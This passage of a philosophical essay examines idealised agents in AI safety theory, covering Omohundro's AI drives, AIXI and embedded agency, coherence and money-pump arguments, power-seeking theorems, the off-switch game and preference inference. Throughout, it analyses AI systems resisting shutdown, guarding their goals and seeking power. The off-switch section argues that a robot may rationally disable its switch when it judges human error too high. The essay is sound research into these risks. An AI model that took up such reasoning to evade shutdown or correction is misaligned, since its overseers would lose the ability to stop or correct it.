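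Staffel and Carr therefore give good reasons to keep the ideal as a standard. But someone who can meet a standard in theory may still fail to meet it in practice, and neither defence would help Herb's adviser predict whether Herb will stop borrowing.

### When someone else will fail

Enoch is mainly concerned with political philosophy, where critics often complain that a theory asks too much of people. He agrees with David Estlund that this is no objection to a theory about what those same people ought to do. For example, if you ought to save a drowning child, being unable to do it may be a good excuse, but being unwilling is not.

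Other people, however, should take an agent's likely failures into account. Suppose Professor Procrastinate has an assistant who answers his invitations. She knows that he is very unlikely to write the review, so she ought to decline. In Enoch's view, she still does everything her own duty requires, because the professor's likely failure is one of the circumstances in which she acts. Similarly, if a child is drowning and you know that the lifeguard won't jump in, you have to jump in yourself, whether or not the lifeguard is doing wrong by staying out.

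An idealised model can give the wrong answer to one person's question because it misdescribes other people. In Enoch's example, a speed limit has to be set for a motorway where the best speed for traffic is 110 kilometres per hour. The limit should be 110 if all drivers would obey it, but 100 may be better if many of them drive about 10% too fast.

Enoch's distinction also helps with the professor's own decision. Some philosophers think people should treat any of their own future behaviour that they cannot now ensure as they would treat other people's behaviour. If the professor can't make sure today that he will write the review, he is in much the same position as his assistant. This doesn't excuse him when the deadline arrives, because by then the writing is up to him.

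Enoch also denies that we generally have to work out the ideal before we can compare real alternatives. He borrows Amartya Sen's example that we can find out which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. The example is right about comparisons, but it does not show that the ideal is useless. Enoch accepts that frictionless mechanics helps us understand real objects, because it reveals regularities that friction hides. We have to check case by case whether an ideal agent helps in the same way.

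### The removal test

One way to test an idealised model is to replace its false assumption with a more realistic one and work out whether the conclusion stays the same, weakens or reverses. This requires stating both the assumption and the conclusion precisely.

Suppose a model assumes that Professor Procrastinate always writes his reviews. Its conclusion that a review by him would be the best outcome holds whatever his real chance of writing it, because it depends only on the values of the outcomes. Its conclusion that he should accept depends on that chance. If the chance is 80%, accepting is still better, but by 3 instead of 5. If it is 30%, he should decline. So we should test each conclusion separately instead of judging the model as a whole.

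Philosophers of science have proposed similar tests. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the view that some biological models can explain a trait by natural selection despite misdescribing migration or random changes in a population. On this view, the false assumptions are irrelevant because correcting them would barely change the predictions.

A modeller cannot always replace a false assumption with the full truth. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers' standard account of how to check idealisations is itself too idealised, and that the assumption replacing a false one need not be as close to reality as that account requires. For the professor, a rough range is often enough. If his colleagues think he finishes between 10% and 40% of his reviews, they can conclude without a theory of procrastination that he should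 decline the book review. If they think the figure is between 40% and 70%, they need to know more about him.

Removing one idealisation at a time can be misleading. Suppose a model assumes that the woman with the fast watch has the right time and knows how long her journey takes, and so predicts that she will be on time. If we correct only the assumption about the journey, the model predicts that she will be late, but if we correct both, it again predicts that she will be on time. When two false assumptions might affect each other, we should therefore remove them together as well as separately.

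A model that fails the test may still be useful for something else. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, argues that idealisations that are not harmless can still help to explain phenomena in physics. The model of the ideal professor helps to explain why the editor asked the real professor first, even though it is no guide to what the real professor should reply.

Some idealisations remove the problem being studied. Enoch points out that a theory of just war for a world where everyone behaved well would contain very little, since nobody would have a reason to fight.

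## Why did AI safety analysis start from ideal agents, and do its conclusions need them?

Early AI safety theorists assumed an ideally rational agent, one that maximises expected utility, which no real machine can do. They left open what the agent wanted, so they kept the problem they were studying, whereas a theory of war that assumed everyone behaves well would remove its own. Some of them thought advanced AI would come so close to the ideal that the error would hardly matter. Others made the assumption to understand a simpler problem before a harder one.

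### Machines that improve themselves

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless their designers deliberately counteracted them. He used the example of a chess-playing robot in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

The robot's goal is to win games, so it has a strong reason to make its own software faster, which will improve its play from then on. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would last just as long, so it needs to understand itself before it changes anything. It also needs to be clear about its goals. If it plays draughts as well as chess, it needs a way to weigh one against the other, and a utility function provides that. Inconsistent choices waste time and energy it could use to win games, so it has a reason to get rid of them.

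Omohundro thought that a machine examining its own design would look for every weakness it had the resources to fix, and would end up behaving like an expected utility maximiser. Firms and animals are under similar pressure because competitors exploit their mistakes, but competition only removes weaknesses that a rival is exploiting at the time.

Omohundro then worked out what such a machine would do. It would protect its utility function, since a later version of itself that wanted something else would win fewer games. It would also try to stop people from turning it off and try to acquire computing time, energy and materials. He allowed for a few cases in which a machine would change its utility function. For example, it might add a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies to deter them from attacking.

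This argument assumes that the machine has a goal, can foresee the effects of changing itself and can make those changes, but not that it is ideal to begin with. Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting machine has no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to change itself, however well it sorted letters.

Omohundro's conclusion is also weaker than it first appears. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a powerful system should come close to the best behaviour for its level of resources. That describes a bounded-optimal program rather than an ideal agent. Such a program might keep some inconsistent habits because removing them would use more resources than they waste. A machine that fixed its faults one at a time could also get worse before it got better, if one fault had been offsetting another.

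### Unlimited computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, had a different reason for studying ideal agents. *Unbounded analysis* illustrates it with the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine, the Mechanical Turk, must have a person hidden inside it. He was right, but he also believed he could prove that no machine would ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess player can reply to a move in many ways.

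In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, and it took another 47 years for Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But unlike Poe, Shannon understood what a chess program had to do. Yudkowsky concludes that if we can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we don't yet understand it and certainly can't solve it with less.

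The inference is sound, because an unlimited computer could run any program that a limited one can. It also helps expose vague ideas. If a philosopher defined the ideal chess program as the one that always picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", a programmer who tried to write it would soon find that nobody had explained how to calculate this goodness.

However, an unlimited agent may be harder to make safe than the machines that engineers will build. More computing power can only improve a program's chess, but it might make a harmless program dangerous by letting it find plans it would otherwise have missed. For decades, ordinary chess programs ran out of time and overlooked threats. Shannon's program does neither, so we can also learn little from it about how weaker programs lose.

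Yudkowsky acknowledges other pitfalls. Nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes in it are more likely to go unnoticed. A theorist can also simplify away the problem they wanted to understand, such as how an AI could build a successor that shares its goals. If they assume that the AI can simulate its successor exactly, the problem becomes easy, because the AI can check what the successor would do. But the AI has to be larger than its successor to run the simulation, so the assumption can't help explain how an AI might safely build something more capable than itself.

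The best-known unbounded agent is AIXI, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, and gives shorter programs more weight: a program *n* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Yudkowsky regards AIXI as a turning point because it let researchers describe misalignment in a completely specified agent. AIXI pursues its reward signal even when doing so conflicts with what the people who set up the signal wanted.

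### An agent inside its world

AIXI is also unrealistic because its definition places it outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen, and nothing in the game can affect his mind. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. AIXI resembles Alexei, so it cannot represent the possibility of dropping an anvil on its own head.

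Emmy has several problems that Alexei doesn't. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store an exact description of it. The usual guarantees about learning assume that the truth is among the hypotheses an agent considers, and for her it never is. If she builds a more intelligent successor, she has to decide whether to trust something she can't fully predict. She is also made of parts, which may work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent to raise the money. The sub-agent cares only about money, so it may suggest plans that look profitable but would destroy the world.

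Emmy may even find it hard to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. Suppose she wants only money and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $5. To work out what she would get by taking the $10, she would normally look at what happens in the cases where she takes it. But she gives those cases a probability of zero, so she has to divide zero by zero.

She could use logic instead. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for a proof about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 is the better choice, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

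"If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing."

If the program proved the statement, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the program can prove this. According to Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, it can prove the statement. The program will therefore find the proof if it searches long enough, and it will take the $5.

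Giving the program more time to search for proofs doesn't help, because the longer search allows it to find the bad proof. Weak-willed people don't make this mistake, so we would be unlikely to discover it by studying them, and we would not discover it by studying Alexei either. Researchers found it by keeping one idealisation, that the agent can search for proofs for a very long time, and dropping another, that the agent is separate from its world.

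Other researchers have since tried the same thing with AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses a version that predicts its own actions along with its observations. This is the most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world, and researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. The analysis produced some negative results but also some positive ones.

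### The money pump

Omohundro's prediction depended on the claim that inconsistent choices waste resources. In his example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose she has $100 and a ticket to Chicago, and a dealer offers to exchange her ticket for one she prefers for $1.

| Exchange | Ticket she now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Chicago | $100 |
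| Chicago for New York | New York | $99 |
| New York for Memphis | Memphis | $98 |
| Memphis for Chicago | Chicago | $97 |

She accepts each exchange because she prefers the new ticket, but she ends up with the ticket she started with and $3 less. After 33 rounds she has $1. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Omohundro and Yudkowsky drew a much more general conclusion. They claimed that any agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is open to losses like these, and that an advanced AI would avoid such losses and so act like an expected utility maximiser. It would not need to contain a list of utilities, as long as its choices fitted one. AI safety researchers call this the coherence argument.

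The claim relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's choices fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The traveller violates one of these, transitivity. Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Independence requires that if she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water. Continuity requires that if she prefers one thing to a second and the second to a third, she would give up the second for a gamble between the other two if the chance of the first was high enough. The coherence argument therefore needs a money pump for every axiom, but the tickets provide one only for a kind of intransitivity.

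### Options that an agent cannot compare

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that the claim is false. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, is about strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something. Thornley uses the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album who prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

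People like her can be money-pumped. She starts with the egg and a dollar, which she may be willing to swap for the album because she doesn't prefer either. Then she may be willing to swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer. But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps, and she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. Thornley shows that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming and she can look ahead. So an agent can avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility.

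The policy can work out badly if she does not know what options she will be offered later. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, gives the example of someone who turns down her first suitor and then has to refuse all the later ones because they are worse. By her own preferences she has lost nothing, as long as she cannot compare being single with being married. But many people would think she had missed out, and a machine that behaved like this might do badly against one that could compare all its options.

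Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley that coherence theorems do exist, and proved one: if an agent puts a price on every exchange and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences requires much less than maximising expected utility. Shah's agent also has complete preferences by definition, because it has a price for everything. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left an assumption unstated. Their disagreement hardly matters for predicting what AI will be like, because the assumption of complete preferences needs an argument either way.

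The follow-up post adds a counterexample that does not depend on incomplete preferences. Suppose a host has secretly chosen a whole number. You can walk away or name a number, and if you name one, you win a prize unless it is the host's, in which case you suffer a loss. No other strategy is sure to do at least as well as walking away, because any number you name might be the host's. But an expected utility maximiser would always play. If the prize is worth 1 and the loss −1,000, she should play whenever she can name a number with less than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the host's. At most 1,001 numbers can have a chance of 1 in 1,001 or more, so she can name any of the infinitely many others. Someone who walks away may be too cautious, but she has not exposed herself to the sure loss that the coherence argument was supposed to demonstrate.

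Economists have long doubted completeness. Robert Aumann, who helped develop utility theory, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) notes. That paper proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can still be described precisely, using a family of utility functions instead of one. We could describe the woman with the album by two functions, one that rates the album above the egg and one that rates it below. She prefers one option to another only when both functions rate it higher. Both rate the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, so she prefers the egg with a dollar, but she has no preference between the album and the egg.

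An observer who assumes completeness may even see a defect where there is none. If we make the woman choose, she might take the album over the egg with a dollar on Monday, and the egg over the album on Tuesday. She would always take the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. If each choice reveals a preference, her preferences form a cycle. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the general point that a fully rational agent can look boundedly rational if we force it to rank options it cannot compare.

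*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) concentrates on continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. Imagine an AI that would never accept any risk of a nuclear accident for the sake of an ordinary gain. It would pay a penny to avoid either a one-in-ten risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. Each payment lowers the risk of what the AI most wants to avoid, though paying may seem excessive. Bales doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid such payments.

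Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that there is a successful money pump for completeness if all we want is a model of how an AI will behave, but he does not develop the point. His suspicion seems hard to defend given Thornley's policy, because an agent that follows the policy will choose differently depending on what it has turned down before, and a model that ignores this will make wrong predictions.

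Bales also rejects the other two steps of the coherence argument, as Harris explains in a summary. These are that AI will avoid exploitation, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would let us predict what it will do. On the first, being open to a money pump harms an agent only if something is likely to operate the pump, and people with inconsistent preferences seldom meet a dealer who knows exactly which trades to offer.

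### Reading goals from behaviour

Shah had already attacked that last step. For any sequence of actions, such as those of a robot that only twitches, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. The robot then maximises expected utility perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, and therefore that coherence does not logically require an agent to pursue a goal in any ordinary sense. Broome's example of Maurice raises a less extreme form of the same difficulty.

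*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* replies that Shah's argument is sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) defends such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that the coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they strictly permit. For example, when the traveller notices that her money is disappearing, it is much more natural for her to decide which city she likes best and go there than to decide that she values going round in circles, although that would also make her choices coherent. If machines also start with rough goals and remove their inconsistencies, they may well become more goal-directed.

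That is plausible for a machine that already has rough goals, but it doesn't tell us where the goals come from. Shah similarly thinks there are good arguments for expecting AI to be goal-directed, but that they are not coherence arguments. Researchers would have to look at how people build and train AI systems, and at what they want the systems for.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has objected that behavioural definitions of agency leave out bounded rationality. An agent can try to do something without taking the best action for it. If a beginner at chess loses her queen on the fifth move, a theorist who looks only for a utility function that fits her moves will conclude that she wanted to lose it. To see that she was trying to win, the theorist has to consider how she thinks, for example that she checks each move for threats but looks only one move ahead. Ngo therefore prefers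 to define goal-directed agency by abilities such as planning, self-awareness and flexibility, each of which an agent can have to a greater or lesser degree.

A defender of the behavioural approach can say that we should look at more of the player's behaviour. If she groans when she sees what she has done, and plays better with more time, we can reasonably infer that she wants to win. This often works for people, because we know roughly which mistakes people make. We know less about how an unfamiliar machine goes wrong, so it is harder to tell whether something it does reflects its aims or a mistake.

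### Does an agent have to be ideal to seek power?

Even if coherence arguments fail, many AI systems may still try to gain power or avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2019) supports this with a mathematical proof. In many environments and for most goals, it is optimal to keep options open, where an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible.

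A robot in a hall with two doors illustrates the argument. The left door leads to a room where it can play chess, sort letters or make tea. Behind the right door, its operators will shut it down permanently. If a goal is a ranking of these four outcomes, there are 24 possible goals. Shutdown ranks highest in six of them, so an optimal robot opens the right door for those six goals and the left door for the other 18, or three quarters.

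We can also show this by swapping values. Whenever a goal makes the robot go right, to shutdown, swapping the values of shutdown and chess gives a goal for which it goes left. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of letters or tea has the same effect. So each goal for which the robot goes right is matched by three for which it goes left.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how well an optimal agent does from there, averaged over many goals. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes is worth 3/4 on average, while a single outcome is worth 1/2. The room on the left therefore gives the robot more power, because it leads to three outcomes instead of one.

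An action that leads to more power is not always better for more goals. In the paper's counterexample, one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal more often. This happens because seeking power can be a detour. If the robot could reach the chessboard, the letters and the kettle directly from the hall, it would not need to go through the room on the left.

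We can apply the removal test by replacing the optimal robot with a more realistic one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to nearly optimal agents. Suppose a clumsy robot does up to 0.2 worse on average than an optimal one. It still gets at least 0.55 on average from the room on the left, while shutdown gives it at most 0.5. If it could do 0.25 worse, we could no longer be sure that the left room was better for it.

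Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) went much further, showing that an agent doesn't need to be near optimal to tend to seek power, so long as changing its goal can redirect its behaviour. The table gives the number of goals, out of 24, for which each robot would be more likely to open each door.

| How the robot chooses | Left more likely | Equally likely | Right more likely |
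|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Picks the best 70% of the time and each of the others 10% | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Picks one of the two best at random | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Always picks the worst outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always opens the right door | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The robot that always picks the worst outcome is as irrational as it could be, but it avoids shutdown for as many goals as the ideal robot does. Its choice still depends on its goal, so the argument from swapping values still works. The random robot usually goes left too, but only because more outcomes lie there, and it would be odd to say it was seeking anything. The robot that always opens the right door does so whatever its goal, so the result does not apply to it.

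The conclusion therefore requires some competence, but not perfect rationality. If the left door had a lock the robot could not open, the robot would end up on the right whatever its goal. To gain power, real agents often have to understand their situation and carry out a plan, and a machine that loses track of its plan halfway through may gain none.

The result also depends on counting every goal equally. If we treated playing chess with the white pieces and with the black pieces as separate outcomes, four of the five outcomes would lie on the left, and the same robot would avoid shutdown for four fifths of its goals instead of three quarters. Developers also don't pick goals at random. They may try to train a robot to accept shutdown, and the calculation doesn't measure how often they will succeed. So three quarters is not an estimate of how likely a real robot is to resist.

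The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. He asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random, and found that it would be biased towards options that leave it more choices later. It would also tend to protect its desires from change and to leave less to chance. A gamble is worth only the average of its possible outcomes, while a sure outcome may be just what the agent wants most, so when there are several options, a sure outcome is more likely to be the best. But Gallow did not find the biases towards acquiring resources and improving oneself that Omohundro had predicted. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligent AI will probably cause a catastrophe.

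Gallow's doubts apply even to an ideal agent. A perfectly rational machine could have little reason to gather resources if they would not help it get what it wanted. Omohundro's chess robot needs electricity and computing time to win games, but a robot that wanted to leave a room exactly as it was might do best by staying still.

In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because we often cannot rank the agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, a job in a bank may give someone more power to buy things, and a seat on the local council more power over planning decisions. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent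 that could control almost everything could achieve almost any goal, so we need to know much less about what it wants.

Omohundro's warning that machines will resist shutdown applies even to inconsistent agents, as long as a machine's goal guides what it does, shutdown would stop it from achieving that goal, and it is able to act against being shut down. His prediction that machines will become expected utility maximisers is less secure, because it requires both the axioms of expected utility theory and a machine that is able and willing to repair itself.

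Dropping the completeness assumption can also change the conclusion about shutdown. Suppose a robot has a preferential gap between shutdown today and shutdown next week, like the woman with the egg and the album. It does not prefer to stay on, so it has no reason to spend money or effort on preventing its operators from turning it off. Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have such gaps. He adds further conditions because a robot with no preference either way might still choose to resist. Counting goals in the hall with two doors would miss this possibility, because every goal there comes with a complete ranking of outcomes, including shutdown.

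## What changes when the human is not an ideal agent?

Thornley's proposal makes shutdown acceptable by changing what the robot prefers. In an older proposal, the robot still maximises expected utility but is unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let them stop it. The older proposal depends on assumptions about the person who can switch the robot off, as well as about the robot.

### The off-switch game

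*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what a human wants without knowing exactly what that is. When the robot considers an action, such as booking her a hotel, it has three options. It can act at once and disable its off switch so that she can't interfere, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

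Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. She knows which it is. The robot's options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore waits, because she will stop the action only when it would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure she will like the hotel.

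Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4.

| Chance that she decides wrongly | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | Waits |
| 20% | 4 | Waits |
| 40% | 2 | Either |
| 50% | 1 | Acts at once |
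| 100% | −4 | Acts at once |

A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it thinks the action has a 90% chance of being good, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10*e*, so it waits only if *e* is below 0.1. In both cases, the robot waits only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

A robot that is uncertain what a rational human wants accepts shutdown because she is the better judge. Assuming that she is rational hid this condition and made the robot's uncertainty seem sufficient on its own. A robot that cares only about her interests, and has no desire to survive, will still disable its off switch if it thinks her judgement is poor enough. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

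However, the robot can act only on its own estimate of *e*. Suppose the human is wrong 5% of the time, but the robot thinks she is wrong half the time. It will act at once and get 2, although waiting would have been worth 5.5. People want an off switch to protect them from a robot's mistakes, which may include its estimate of how often they are wrong.

Making the robot extremely unsure of itself is not a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

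The original paper assumed that people are wrong more often when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and errors and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which the human acts rationally with a fixed probability.

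### A rational human may not know enough

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the human perfectly rational but stopped assuming that she knows everything the machine knows. In their example, an AI assistant has some code that will delete files from her computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code suits only one of them. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

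| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Only the human knows the version, and only the assistant can see the code. If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. But if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So the best assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though there is nothing wrong with her agency.

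Garber and colleagues prove that telling the human more can make the assistant ask her less often, even though it could always leave the decision to her if she knew everything it knew. They also note a result by Freedman and Gleave that the original conclusions hold only if asking does not reduce the payoff. If asking reduced the payoff by 1 in the hotel example, waiting would be worth 5 − 10*e*, and the robot would wait only while *e* was below 0.3.

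The game also idealises the robot. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes a robot that thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking the owner first has an expected value of 40.5, so the robot should ask. But if it sometimes mishears yes as no, or no as yes, then by the same arithmetic an error rate of just over 1% makes booking at once the better choice.

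Neth adds that a robot might not value the information. If it gives extra weight to the worst that could happen, it may avoid free information because the information could be misleading. It may also reject free information if it is not certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. A sensible robot would have some doubt about this, because perfect revision takes so much computation that a real machine can't count on doing it.

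Part of the original result still holds when the human is less than ideal. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person who tells a robot which of two options she prefers, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, but who may choose at random when the two are almost equally good. They find that the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, though this uncertainty is not sufficient.

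### Inferring what people want

A robot also has to find out what people want, and it could try to do this by watching them. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the behaviour that brings the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

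To do this, a program needs a model of how people's wants lead to their behaviour. Early methods assumed that people act optimally. Researchers now often use the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If two options have values *u*₁ and *u*₂, the probability of choosing the first is

exp(*u*₁) ÷ (exp(*u*₁) + exp(*u*₂))

where exp is the exponential function. If tea is worth 2 to a man and coffee is worth 1, he will choose tea 73% of the time. A program that sees him choose tea on 73% of mornings can work backwards and conclude that tea is worth 1 more to him than coffee.

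This works when people slip at random, but not when they keep making the same mistake. Suppose the woman with the unfinished report answers messages on nine mornings out of ten. The program will estimate that messages are worth about 2.2 more to her than the report. If she does the same for another year, that estimate will only become more certain.

Owain Evans and colleagues tried to infer people's biases and preferences together in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). One bias they considered is hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay greatly reduces how much someone values a reward, but a further delay matters much less. Suppose the woman divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Answering messages gives her a reward of 3 immediately, while working on the report gives her a reward of 10 when she hands it in four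 days later.

| When she compares them | Messages | Report | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week before | 3 ÷ 8 = 0.4 | 10 ÷ 12 = 0.8 | Report |
| On the day | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | Messages |

A week before, she would willingly set a lock on her messages. A program that accounted for this bias could infer from both the lock and the messages that she values the report more.

### Why behaviour is not enough

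Someone has to specify which biases a program like this should look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we can't infer those biases from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a planner, which turns his wants into behaviour and includes all his biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. If a man drinks tea every morning and never coffee, for example, there are at least three possible explanations.

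| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | He picks what he wants most |
| Coffee | He picks what he wants least |
| Neither | He takes tea whatever he wants |

We can do the same for everything he does. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly his behaviour. So even if the observer knew what he would do in every possible situation, she could not rule out any view of what he wants.

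Preferring the simplest explanation of the man's behavior doesn't settle what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Reversing both what the man wants and how he chooses adds very little to the program, so the true explanation and its reverse are about equally simple. The explanation on which he wants nothing may even be simpler than the true one, because the true one has to describe his biases in detail. For instance, thinking of an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

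Nobody would think that the man wants coffee and always picks what he wants least, because we already assume that people usually do things that help them get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that a machine needs some of them too. The phone experiment relied on the assumption that people generally accept things that help them. Without it, setting a limit wouldn't have been evidence that people wanted to use their phones less. The assumption is reasonable, and it doesn't require people to be ideal agents, only competent often enough for their mistakes to stand out.

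Looking inside a person's head might help us work out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. If we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner, we could tell which motive she had, provided we knew which of her thoughts were about what.

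The result also makes the off-switch problem harder, because a machine that can explain any behaviour as a mistake can explain someone pressing the off switch that way too.

### How much does a wrong model matter?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much its errors affect the result. The Boltzmann model can magnify small errors. If someone chooses tea over coffee 99% of the time, the inferred value of tea to her is 4.6 higher than that of coffee. If she chooses it 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9, so a change of less than one percentage point in her behaviour increases the inferred gap by half.

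Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that someone could construct a small bias that causes an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also found reasonable assumptions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. Under these assumptions, halving the model's error halves the maximum reward error, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it will never be perfect.

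Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out how far people can depart from the standard models before a program draws wrong conclusions about what those people want. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that even a very slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors. These results are compatible with those of Hong and Bhatia, who rule out the worst cases by assumption. Whether real human biases are among those cases is an empirical question.

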